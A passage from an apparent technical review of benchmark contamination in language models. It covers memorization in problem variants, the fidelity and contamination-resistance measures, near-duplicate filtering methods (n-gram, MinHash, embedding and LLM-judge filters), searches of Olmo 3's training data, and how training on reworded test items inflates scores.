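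Huang and colleagues also read some of the wrong answers from cases where a model failed the method-changing variant but had solved the seed or its value variant. In a sample of 20, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be between about 19% and 64%. In all, o1-mini made 56 errors of this kind, on a fifth of the test problems. If memorization caused 40% of them, it lowered the model's score by about 8 points, and ordinary mistakes, such as overlooked cases, lowered it by 12.

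It is also hard to tell memorization from careless reading. In the round-table problem described earlier, the order of the presenters matters in the variant but not in the seed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of those 10, it ignored the order and gave the seed's answer, 1/12, a mistake that a student who had never seen the seed could also make.

An error by o1-mini points more clearly to memory. The seed asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation, while the variant changes the equation and asks only for the smallest, which is 10. o1-mini failed the variant in five of 20 attempts, each time by giving both 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for all solutions.

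The seed's answer made up less than 10% of the errors on method-changing variants for 15 of the 18 models, and at most 16% for the other three. The responses also almost never repeated the response to the seed, so most of these failures were not recitation.

Huang and colleagues then gave models the seed and its solution in the prompt, which shows how knowing the seed affects a model's answers. On value variants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. On method-changing variants, it solved 57 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, so its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.5%. o1-mini gained 24 problems and lost 24. Some of these switches would happen on any second attempt, but the seed's solution evidently helped at least as often as it misled. However, reading a solution in the prompt is different from training on it, and the researchers suspect that training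 on a narrow range of problems would do more harm.

### Newer models and the effect of filtering

The models in these studies are mostly old, and many are small. Singh and colleagues used GSM-SEM to test 12 newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, in 14 configurations. Their retold variants keep the seed's numbers, calculation and answer, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in scores. A model that remembers only the final answer would still be right if it recognized the retold problem.

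How far the score falls depends heavily on the strictness filter described earlier, which discards some of the variants that all three reference models solve or all three fail. The similarity band determines which of these variants are kept.

| Similarity band | Variants kept | Average fall | Configurations with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 685 | 2.3 points | 11 of 14 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 498 | 2.8 points | 12 of 14 |
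| 0.35 to 0.65 | 386 | 3.3 points | 13 of 14 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 (main setting) | 300 | 4.0 points | 14 of 14 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 199 | 5.9 points | 14 of 14 |
| Only disagreements kept | 111 | 12.0 points | 14 of 14 |

The 111 variants on which the reference models disagreed are 16% of the unfiltered set but account for about 85% of the total loss in score. On the other 574, the tested models did almost as well as on the seeds. The 85% figure comes from multiplying the number of variants in each group by the group's average loss. It is approximate because the published averages give each seed equal weight, however many variants it has.

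Since the seeds didn't go through the filter, the unfiltered 2.3 points are the best estimate of how much retelling lowers scores. Even that small drop may have little to do with new facts or stories. When Singh and colleagues only reworded the seeds, the same models lost 1.2 points on average, about half as much. On GSM-Symbolic's value variants, they lost 2.4 points. Faulty items could explain part of that 2.4-point loss. Each template counts for one point out of 100, so the template about the cod with missing weights could by itself lower a perfect model's score by up to a point.

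Changing both the numbers and the story lowered scores more, by 8.3 points on average in the main setting. The filter again caused a good part of the drop. Without it, Grok 3's score fell by 2.1 points instead of 7.1, and Llama 3.1 405B's by 6.2 instead of 9.7.

Some retold variants are harder even though the final calculation is the same. In one variant, Arjun spends all but $11 of his $1,100 on four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. Another variant from the same seed has the same answer, but it gives the prices in cents and says that the shopper has 1% of her money left, so the solver has to convert the units and work out the percentage first. Singh and colleagues found that models often made mistakes of scale on problems like this, such as treating $1,200 as $12.

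Retelling can also make a problem easier. One seed asks how much Watson earned in April from a weekly wage and bonus, without saying how many weeks to count. Models did better on a variant that specifies four weeks. The average score can therefore fall even when models do better on some variants.

Singh and colleagues also tried their method on three benchmarks outside grade-school mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 5% on puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, but hardly at all on LogicBench, from 2024, or NLR-BIRD, from November 2025. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized the older, better-known benchmark. But the benchmarks differ in the skills they test as well as in age. The BIG-Bench Hard variants also include the restaurant scheduling problem, whose stored answer is wrong, and errors like that lower a score whether or not a model has seen the seeds.

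## Do variants give a true score for a model that has seen the originals?

When a model has trained on a public benchmark, an evaluator can test it on variants of the questions. The evaluator wants the score the model would have gotten on the originals if it had never seen them. That score usually can't be measured, because no clean copy of the model exists. Researchers therefore take a model that probably hasn't seen the benchmark, contaminate it on purpose, and check whether its results on the variants match its results on the originals before contamination.

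### Why average scores can mislead

The table shows an invented model on five questions and their variants, before and after contamination.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 40% |
| Contaminated model, originals | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
| Clean model, variants | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 20% |
| Contaminated model, variants | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

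The contaminated model scores 80% on the originals and 40% on the variants. Harder questions could also cause such a fall, though some researchers have counted it as success. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a reanalysis in which clean models lost about 21 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, just because the questions were reworded. Rewriting can also raise scores. *RePro* (2026), which rewrites mathematics problems and verifies them with formal proofs, found that rewriting did not consistently raise or lower scores.

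A stricter test is whether the contaminated model's score on the variants matches the clean model's score on the originals. Both are 40% here, but only because two errors cancel. The variants are harder, since the clean model solves one of them but two of the originals, and the leak still helps the contaminated model with Q4.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, found a real case of this while studying methods that suppress memorized answers as a model writes. They contaminated Llama-2-7B with half of GSM8K's test questions. One method brought the model's average score to within about 2 points of the clean model's. But its chance of solving an individual question differed from the clean model's by 19 points on average, higher on some questions and lower on others.

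### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues proposed two measures that compare results question by question. Write R(M, D) for the list of a clean model's results on the original benchmark, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. D′ is the updated benchmark, M′ is the model after training on the originals, and H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then:

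fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

Fidelity is the fraction of questions on which the clean model gets the same result on the original and the variant. In the example, this happens only on Q3 and Q4, so fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. Resistance is the fraction of variants on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. They differ only on Q4, so resistance is 4/5, or 0.8.

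A good method needs both high fidelity and high resistance. Leaving the benchmark unchanged always gives a fidelity of 1, but in this example it gives a resistance of only 0.6, because contamination changes the results on Q3 and Q4. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would probably give high resistance but low fidelity.

Much of the benefit comes from simply testing the clean model on the variants, since its 20% score is enough to detect both errors in the example. Matching individual questions also catches sets in which some variants are harder than their seeds and others are easier, but the differences cancel out in the clean model's average.

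### Twenty ways of updating a benchmark

Sun and colleagues applied these measures to ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and five benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and RepliQA (fictional people and places). They started with 14 models and dropped four that at least one of three leak-detection methods had flagged. Such methods can miss leaks, so some of the ten may still have seen a benchmark. RepliQA is the least likely to have leaked because it was new and its facts are invented.

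The researchers then contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways, both of which showed the model every question three times. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained three times on the benchmark alone. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by an average of 12 points after mild contamination and 18 after intensive.

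Sixteen of the 20 updating methods aim to preserve a question's meaning. They include adding typos, swapping in synonyms, translating the question, and shuffling the answer options. A combination called ITD adds a relevant scenario, changes the sentence structure, swaps in synonyms, and rewords the options. MPA does all of that and also adds wrong options and shuffles them.

For the other four methods, GPT-4o writes a new question and supplies the answer. "Mimicking", for example, turned a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans into one about the Moon's effect on tides. The three "extension" methods produce questions that test recall, application or analysis of the same concepts. The researchers tried these four methods only on ARC and MMLU. The table shows some of the results, with resistance measured after intensive contamination.

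| Method | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Typos | 0.913 | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.880 | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| ITD | 0.846 | 0.917 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.719 | 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Mimicking | 0.763 | 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.893 |
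| Recall extension | 0.766 | 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.965 |
| Application extension | 0.728 | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.930 |
| Analysis extension | 0.763 | 0.974 | 0.666 | 0.964 |

None of the 16 meaning-preserving methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five benchmarks. But ITD's average resistance was 1.4 to 13 points higher than the unchanged benchmark's on all five, under both kinds of contamination. The significance test included only ten models, and contamination affected them very differently. Intensive contamination raised Yi-1.5-6B's ARC score by 40 points and no other model's by more than 16. ITD probably reduces the effect of a leak slightly, but it also changed the clean models' results on 4% to 21% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

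Rewording did little to increase GSM8K's resistance to contamination. After intensive contamination, resistance was 0.737 for the original questions and 0.771 for ITD, the best method. None of the 20 methods uses a template to generate new numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how well value variants would do.

All four meaning-changing methods raised resistance significantly on both benchmarks. Their fidelity was about 0.15 lower on average than that of the meaning-preserving methods.

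Sun and colleagues give examples of low-fidelity variants. One ARC question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. Its analysis extension asks how this reaction compares with other acid-base neutralizations in the products formed, which Sun and colleagues consider a much more complex question. In TruthfulQA, the answer to "At what age can you vote?" is that it depends on the country. MPA added an introduction about democracy in the United States and asked for the minimum voting age there, so the original answer was no longer right.

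### What the two measures miss

Fidelity can be low even when nothing is wrong with the variants. Shuffling the answer options does not change a question's content, but its fidelity was only 0.850 on ARC and 0.814 on MMLU. The models' answers to many of these questions evidently depended on the order of the options, and a method that exposes this kind of fragility gets a lower fidelity score as a result.

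Randomness in a model's answers has a similar effect. If a model has probability p of solving a question, two independent attempts get the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Hou and colleagues ran one clean model twice on the same GSM8K questions, and the results differed on 19% of them. By this measure, an unchanged benchmark would have a fidelity of 0.81. When they sampled 50 answers per question and compared the share that was correct, the average difference between two runs fell to 4 points.

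Randomness of this kind probably had little effect on Sun and colleagues' GSM8K results. Translating the questions into Chinese and back left 98.5% of the clean models' results unchanged, which would be unlikely if the models were answering at random.

Low fidelity can also mean that the variant is the better question. If the original's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Correcting the key in the variant gives the model credit, which lowers fidelity.

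Resistance has the opposite problem, because it can be high for bad variants. If the clean model solves 97% of them, a leak can improve at most 3% of the results. This may partly explain why the extensions did so well. If a clean model solved every variant, fidelity would equal its accuracy on the originals. The published accuracy gains and retained answers imply that this accuracy was very roughly 60% on MMLU and 70% on ARC. The recall and analysis extensions had fidelities of about 0.66 and 0.76, not far from those values, so their questions may have been easy. A complex-sounding question can be easy if its wrong options are implausible. For example, one extension question about the Sun and the oceans included the wrong option that most currents come from geothermal activity.

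Variants can score well on both fidelity and resistance when the questions are too hard. On RepliQA, translation into Chinese had a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.959 after intensive contamination, compared with 0.597 for the unchanged questions. No other benchmark produced such a good combination. But the questions were about fictional people, so clean models could only guess. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from contamination, so it can't have solved more than 7.1% of the questions beforehand, and all ten models probably averaged about 4%.

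When a model fails nearly every question in both languages, fidelity is necessarily high. The resistance score still shows that answers memorized in English helped little in Chinese. But a test that every clean model fails doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. On GSM8K, where clean models could solve many of the problems, translation into Chinese raised resistance only from 0.737 to 0.750.

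Hou and colleagues show how to correct for this. If every question counted equally, a contaminated model that failed them all would look closer to the clean Llama-2 than the untreated contaminated model did, because the clean model rarely solved most of the questions. They therefore grouped questions by the clean model's chance of solving them, averaged the errors within each group, and then averaged across groups. With this method, a model that failed every question came out worst. A benchmark builder could group variants in the same way before calculating resistance.

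Resistance also counts changes unrelated to the leak. After mild contamination, about 18% of the results on the original GSM8K questions changed from wrong to right, but about 7% went from right to wrong. Memorizing an answer wouldn't make a model get the question wrong, so those losses probably came from side effects of the extra training. Holding some questions out of the training data would help separate these side effects from memorization.

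### How much of a leak survives rewording?

Opoku and Banahene used such a control. They rewrote 200 GSM8K questions, keeping the numbers and answers, and trained four small models on the original wording of 100 of them. They trained each model four times and compared its change in accuracy on the leaked questions with its change on the other 100.

Relative to the unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About 76% of the leak's benefit carried over to the paraphrases (95% interval 50% to 113%). The share can exceed 100% because a model can gain more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording, as StableLM-2-1.6B did (21 points against 18). Comparing that model's scores on originals and paraphrases would have shown no sign of a leak.

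The effect may differ in size for larger models, since these had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and for less concentrated leaks. Part of the gain also came from the models forgetting less on the leaked questions than on the unleaked ones, where OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points in one run.

In a separate experiment on ARC, StableLM was trained on questions together with the text of the correct option. Its relative gain was 49 points on the leaked wording, which may be an understatement because the model answered every leaked question correctly and could not score higher. The gain was 51 points when only the question was reworded, because the memorized option was still there to pick. Rewording the options too reduced the gain to 24 points, which is still a large advantage.

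*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on originals and on paraphrases, and no model moved more than three places between the two. When the study added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, the worst affected fell 17 places on paraphrases, so paraphrasing can expose a heavy leak. But of two models with lighter contamination, one fell only four places and the other rose one. If much of a leak's benefit carries over to paraphrases, the two rankings could agree because scores are inflated in both.

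### Can a variant stay close to its seed and escape the leak?

The conflict is greatest for questions that test a single fact. A model that learned the products of the acid reaction from a leaked question can use that fact however the question is worded. Asking about a different reaction avoids the leak but lowers fidelity, because a clean model may answer one question correctly and not the other.

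Some newer papers report good resistance to contamination but don't establish whether their variants measure the same ability as the originals. *JudgeAgent* (2025) generates follow-up questions from a benchmark's originals. Training on the originals raised scores on them much more than on the follow-ups, but this doesn't show that both sets measure the same ability. *RustMizan* (2026), which tests whether models can find security flaws in Rust code, trained models on its original items and tested them on three altered sets. Training on the originals still strongly affected scores after Rust-specific changes, so the benchmark's developers recommend those changes for testing robustness instead. The term "contamination resistance" can also mislead. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), it concerns how often a model can guess a hidden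 wrong option.

An evaluator who only needs an average score can relax fidelity. Clean models must find the new set as hard as the old one overall, but they needn't get the same result on each pair of questions. GSM1k takes this approach. People wrote its problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, but none has a particular seed, so fidelity doesn't apply. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same. Opoku and Banahene point out that such a gap measures dependence on a benchmark's whole style, including its problem types, phrasing and typical answers, not just on the wording of particular questions.

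## How common are near-duplicates in training data, and can they be removed?

The experiments in the previous section contaminated models on purpose. Near-duplicates of test items also get into ordinary training data by accident, and developers try to filter them out before training.

### Where they come from

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three ways benchmark problems get into training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include them. A forum thread about Maya's pencils would be an example of the first.

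Synthetic data can introduce many near-duplicates, because developers make training problems from seeds much as benchmark builders make variants. If a developer and a builder both start from Maya's problem, the training exercises and the new test items belong to the same family, even if neither has seen the other's work. Shared seeds are common. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) cites an audit that traced 1.45 million mathematics training problems to twenty original sources.

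Synthetic exercises can also duplicate test problems unintentionally. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. A benchmark's own training set can overlap with its test set too. For example, one MATH test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training problem asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

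Some tasks are so ordinary that many people set them independently. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a program that computes the volume of a sphere, and Olmo 3's training data contains a short C program for the same task. The problem and the program could have been written without knowledge of each other.

### Matching words

The most common filter removes training documents that share n-grams with a test item. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *K2-Horizon* uses runs of 8 tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses runs of 13 and removes a document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct runs.

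Changing 18 to 24 in the pencil seed is enough to remove every 13-word match. The seed has 21 words, which gives nine 13-word sequences, and all nine contain 18, the tenth word. Shorter sequences are more robust, since six of the fourteen 8-word sequences survive that change. But Omar's problem also has a new name, new pronouns and two more new numbers. The longest run it shares with Maya's is five words ("class How many pencils does"), so 8-word matching would miss it too.

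Short sequences also produce false matches. "Ana has 40 pencils and gives half of them to her class. How many pencils does she have left?" is a different problem, but it shares three 8-word sequences with the seed. Yang and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions can match just because they have the same answer options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". False matches may explain why filtering in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) removed 17.4% of one multilingual dataset but at most 1.4% of any other listed text dataset.

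MinHash tolerates small changes better. It treats each text as a set of short sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in total. Maya's problem has 19 three-word sequences. Changing 18 to 24 alters three of them, so the two versions share 16 of 22 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.73. Changing all three numbers lowers the similarity to 10 out of 28, or 0.36.

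Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long. Instead, a formula assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the computer keeps only the lowest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the documents' lowest numbers match only if that sequence is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many formulas (Xin used 128) gives each document a short list of numbers, and the share that match between two documents is a good estimate of their similarity.

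MinHash still misses a retold variant such as the baker's problem, because the variant shares hardly any three-word sequences with the seed. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, uses MinHash with a cutoff of 0.7 and adds an embedding check to catch paraphrases.

### Matching meaning

An embedding filter embeds every test and training item, then removes training items whose cosine similarity to a test item exceeds a threshold. This can catch the baker's problem but also remove different problems on the same topic, such as the method-changing variant in which Maya buys packs for seven friends.

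Xin measured how often this happens in 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. The collections held about 1.67 million items, and the tests were six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500. Of 80 sampled training items that resembled a test item, a threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59. Two reviewers compared those 59 with the test items and found that 52 were different problems.

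Raising the threshold reduces such errors but leaves more true duplicates undetected, and no single threshold suits every subject. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

### Adding a judge

Yang and colleagues built a filter called the LLM Decontaminator, which combines embeddings with a language model. For each test item, it finds the training items with the most similar embeddings, then uses a strong model (GPT-4 in 2023) to judge whether each one is a rewording of the test item. The model checks only a few candidates per test item, which keeps the number of model calls manageable.

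The researchers tested the LLM Decontaminator on MMLU and HumanEval, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each set of questions. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates with the share of true duplicates that are flagged; 1 is perfect. The LLM Decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.995 on reworded and translated items, while matching 10-word sequences scored 0. That zero was largely guaranteed, because the researchers kept rewording each item until a word-matching filter no longer detected it. The random pairs were also easier to recognize as non-duplicates than different problems on the same topic would have been.

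Xin included such near misses. The table shows results for three collections that were not used in the initial tests. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were true leaks, and recall is the share of known leaks that the rule flagged. The last column covers all 16 collections.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match, shared sequences or MinHash | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
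| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Exact match, or candidates approved by an LLM judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The last rule also uses fixed thresholds for candidates that the judge hasn't read. If uncertain cases count as errors, its precision is 94% here and was 81% in the initial tests. The recall figures cover only leaks that at least one search method found, so true recall is lower by an unknown amount.

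The judge-based rule removed only 0.08% of the training items, but even a small share of duplicates can contaminate a large share of a benchmark. If a million training documents include one duplicate of each of a test's 100 items, the whole test is contaminated even though only 0.01% of the documents are duplicates.

### Searching Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of test problems. They covered a random 1% of the text used in its main training and all the data used afterwards to turn it into an assistant. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive-programming problems, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each match was a duplicate and Gemini 3 Pro to review the pairs Flash flagged.

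To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 190 items by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs they labelled as exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. They regard both figures as lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and they searched only part of the data. But false alarms can also inflate these figures, since one is enough to count a problem as having a duplicate. On MBPP, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs, so 100 unrelated candidates would include at least one false alarm about 99% of the time. The second judge should have removed many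 of these.

The MBPP result doesn't depend on such errors, since about 90% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces only 28.4% did, so the 75.9% figure depends much more on how well the judges handled weaker matches.

Other benchmarks gave very different results. The team found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long reasoning stories. But at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error its developers have since fixed.

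The researchers then ran the filters that several developers had described, and some standard alternatives, on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 matching characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram match (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
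| MinHash at 0.8, with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates probably understate how well the filters work on raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the training data before the search, which removed many of the duplicates that word matching could catch. The comparison also leaves out embedding search with a judge, which the researchers used to find the pairs.

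### How much depends on the definition?

Spiesberger and colleagues gave the second judge instructions that were looser than their definition of a semantic duplicate. The judge could accept a training problem that supplied important insight for "a major part" of the test problem. Under that wording, an exercise that only requires finding the number of pencils in 5 packs of 12 might count as a duplicate of Maya's problem, although the definition excludes it.

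One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. The search matched it with an exercise on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a solver who knows the second still has to think of that step. The sphere program is also a looser match than it looks, because it divides the whole numbers 4 and 3, which gives 1 in C, and so returns only three-quarters of the true volume. The judge accepted the match because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

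The researchers had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Logical opposite of the test problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

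Counting only the first three types would keep 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The remaining CodeForces pairs, about 312, could cover at most 67% of the problems, and probably far fewer because some problems have several duplicates. The share of MBPP problems covered would probably fall less, since most of them have many duplicates.

The filters are weak even under a narrower definition that counts only the first three types. If every pair they removed belonged to those types, they would still have caught only about 40% of such pairs for CodeForces and 2% for MBPP.

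Researchers disagree most about value variants. Xin counts a problem with new numbers and a new answer as a different problem, so some of the 52 "wrong" removals would be correct under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in GSM8K and left the question open. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 in the test problem and 47 in the training problem.

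Diane's problem is harmless if the filter only has to stop a model from memorizing answers, but it is a leak if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find the method itself.

### Could a developer remove them all?

Semantic duplicates are so rare that removing all of them would be difficult. Spiesberger and colleagues used the share of close matches that were duplicates to estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. This estimate is uncertain because it implies about 140,000 duplicates per problem in the roughly 350 million texts they searched, but they mention only tens to a hundred in an appendix.

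They also trained smaller models to imitate the judge, as a filter that takes less compute. The MBPP version found 125 of 140 duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. Those error rates are low, but a quarter of the pairs in the test set were duplicates. At the same rates, among 10,000 ordinary training examples with 4 duplicates, the filter would correctly remove three or four examples and wrongly remove about 71. Running an embedding search first would help by discarding most of the unrelated examples.

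A thorough filter would also remove a lot of ordinary teaching material, such as exercises on spheres and sorting. For a benchmark of common tasks, replacing the test may be easier than cleaning the data.

### Searching a trillion words

Spiesberger and colleagues searched only a sample of Olmo 3's main training data because embedding all of it would have cost too much. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster search method that allows for small changes in wording. The researchers used it on FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of educational web text.

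The method relies on an index that lists the text's word sequences in sorted order, so a computer can find an exact phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For inexact searches, it also uses word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. Given "olympics gold medalist", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that never occur in the collection. It then adds words similar to "gold", drops the two-word phrases that never occur, and continues in the same way. The results include "olympics silver medalist". Dropping phrases early keeps the number of combinations from growing too large, and 95% of test searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

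To look for contamination, the researchers split each test question into every overlapping 10-token sequence and flagged the question if at least 80% of those sequences had a close match in the collection. Maya's problem has 12 such sequences if each word counts as a token, so at least 10 would need a match.

Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. The inexact search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. Of these 29, 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation, and 11 had different numbers. One MATH problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The collection contains the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

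The search added so few questions partly because it compares texts word by word. It can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would probably miss the baker's problem, whose sentences are structured differently from Maya's. It works best for finding value variants that keep their seed's wording, which 13-word matching misses.

### Testing a model when its data are closed

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only examine the model. They can, for example, check whether it reproduces test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four recent models against 20 benchmarks this way, and warns that finding no match doesn't prove the training data is clean. A model trained on reworded items wouldn't be expected to reproduce the original wording.

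Liang and colleagues designed their method, DVD, for reworded and altered items. They have a model answer the same question 50 times, with some randomness. In each answer, they take the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, p, and calculate

D = (1/T) × Σ log p

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. The DVD score is the variance of D over the 50 answers.

The idea is that a model trained on a variant of the question will sometimes follow a remembered solution and sometimes work without one. If D averaged −0.2 in half its answers and −0.6 in the other half, switching between the two would by itself add 0.04 to the variance of D. A model that had never seen the problem would have no remembered solution to switch to, so its D should vary less.

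The researchers tested DVD on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on variants of questions from a mathematics benchmark and a general one. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a contaminated question gets a higher score than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. DVD's AUC ranged from 0.667 to 0.771, and it beat seven other methods in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. In the other combination, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.681, against DVD's 0.667.

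At these levels, DVD ranks a clean question above a contaminated one in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons, so a high score is weak evidence that any particular question leaked. Questions with several valid solutions can also have high variance without a leak. The researchers left out closed models because they couldn't contaminate them for a controlled test. DVD also requires a model's token probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

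## How much does training on near-duplicates raise benchmark scores?

Suppose a test contains Maya's pencil problem, and a model trains on the baker's rolls problem, a semantic duplicate. The training could help the model solve Maya's problem. It could also help with other problems on the same test, since they have similar wording and methods, or with a different test of school arithmetic.

To separate these effects, researchers make duplicates of only half the items in a benchmark. They train a model on the duplicates, then test it on the original items in the half with duplicates, the half without, and a related benchmark as a control. If the model improves equally on both halves, training on a duplicate of an item gives no extra help with that item. If it improves on the half without duplicates but not on the control, Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalization.

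### Reworded tests in 2023

Yang and colleagues showed early on how much near-duplicates can raise a score. They reworded the test items of three benchmarks, trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded items, and tested the models on the originals. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
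| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

For comparison, the far larger GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval.

Even training on translated duplicates raised scores. Llama 2 13B reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on the questions in Chinese, but CodeLlama 13B reached only 48.2% on HumanEval after training on solutions translated into C. A model can use a fact it learned in Chinese to answer a question in English, but it still has to rewrite a C solution in Python.

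These figures measure the effect of heavy exposure rather than an accidental leak. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama models on the reworded MMLU test 16 times. They used duplicates of the whole test, so they had no unseen questions for checking whether the models had learned anything beyond those particular questions.

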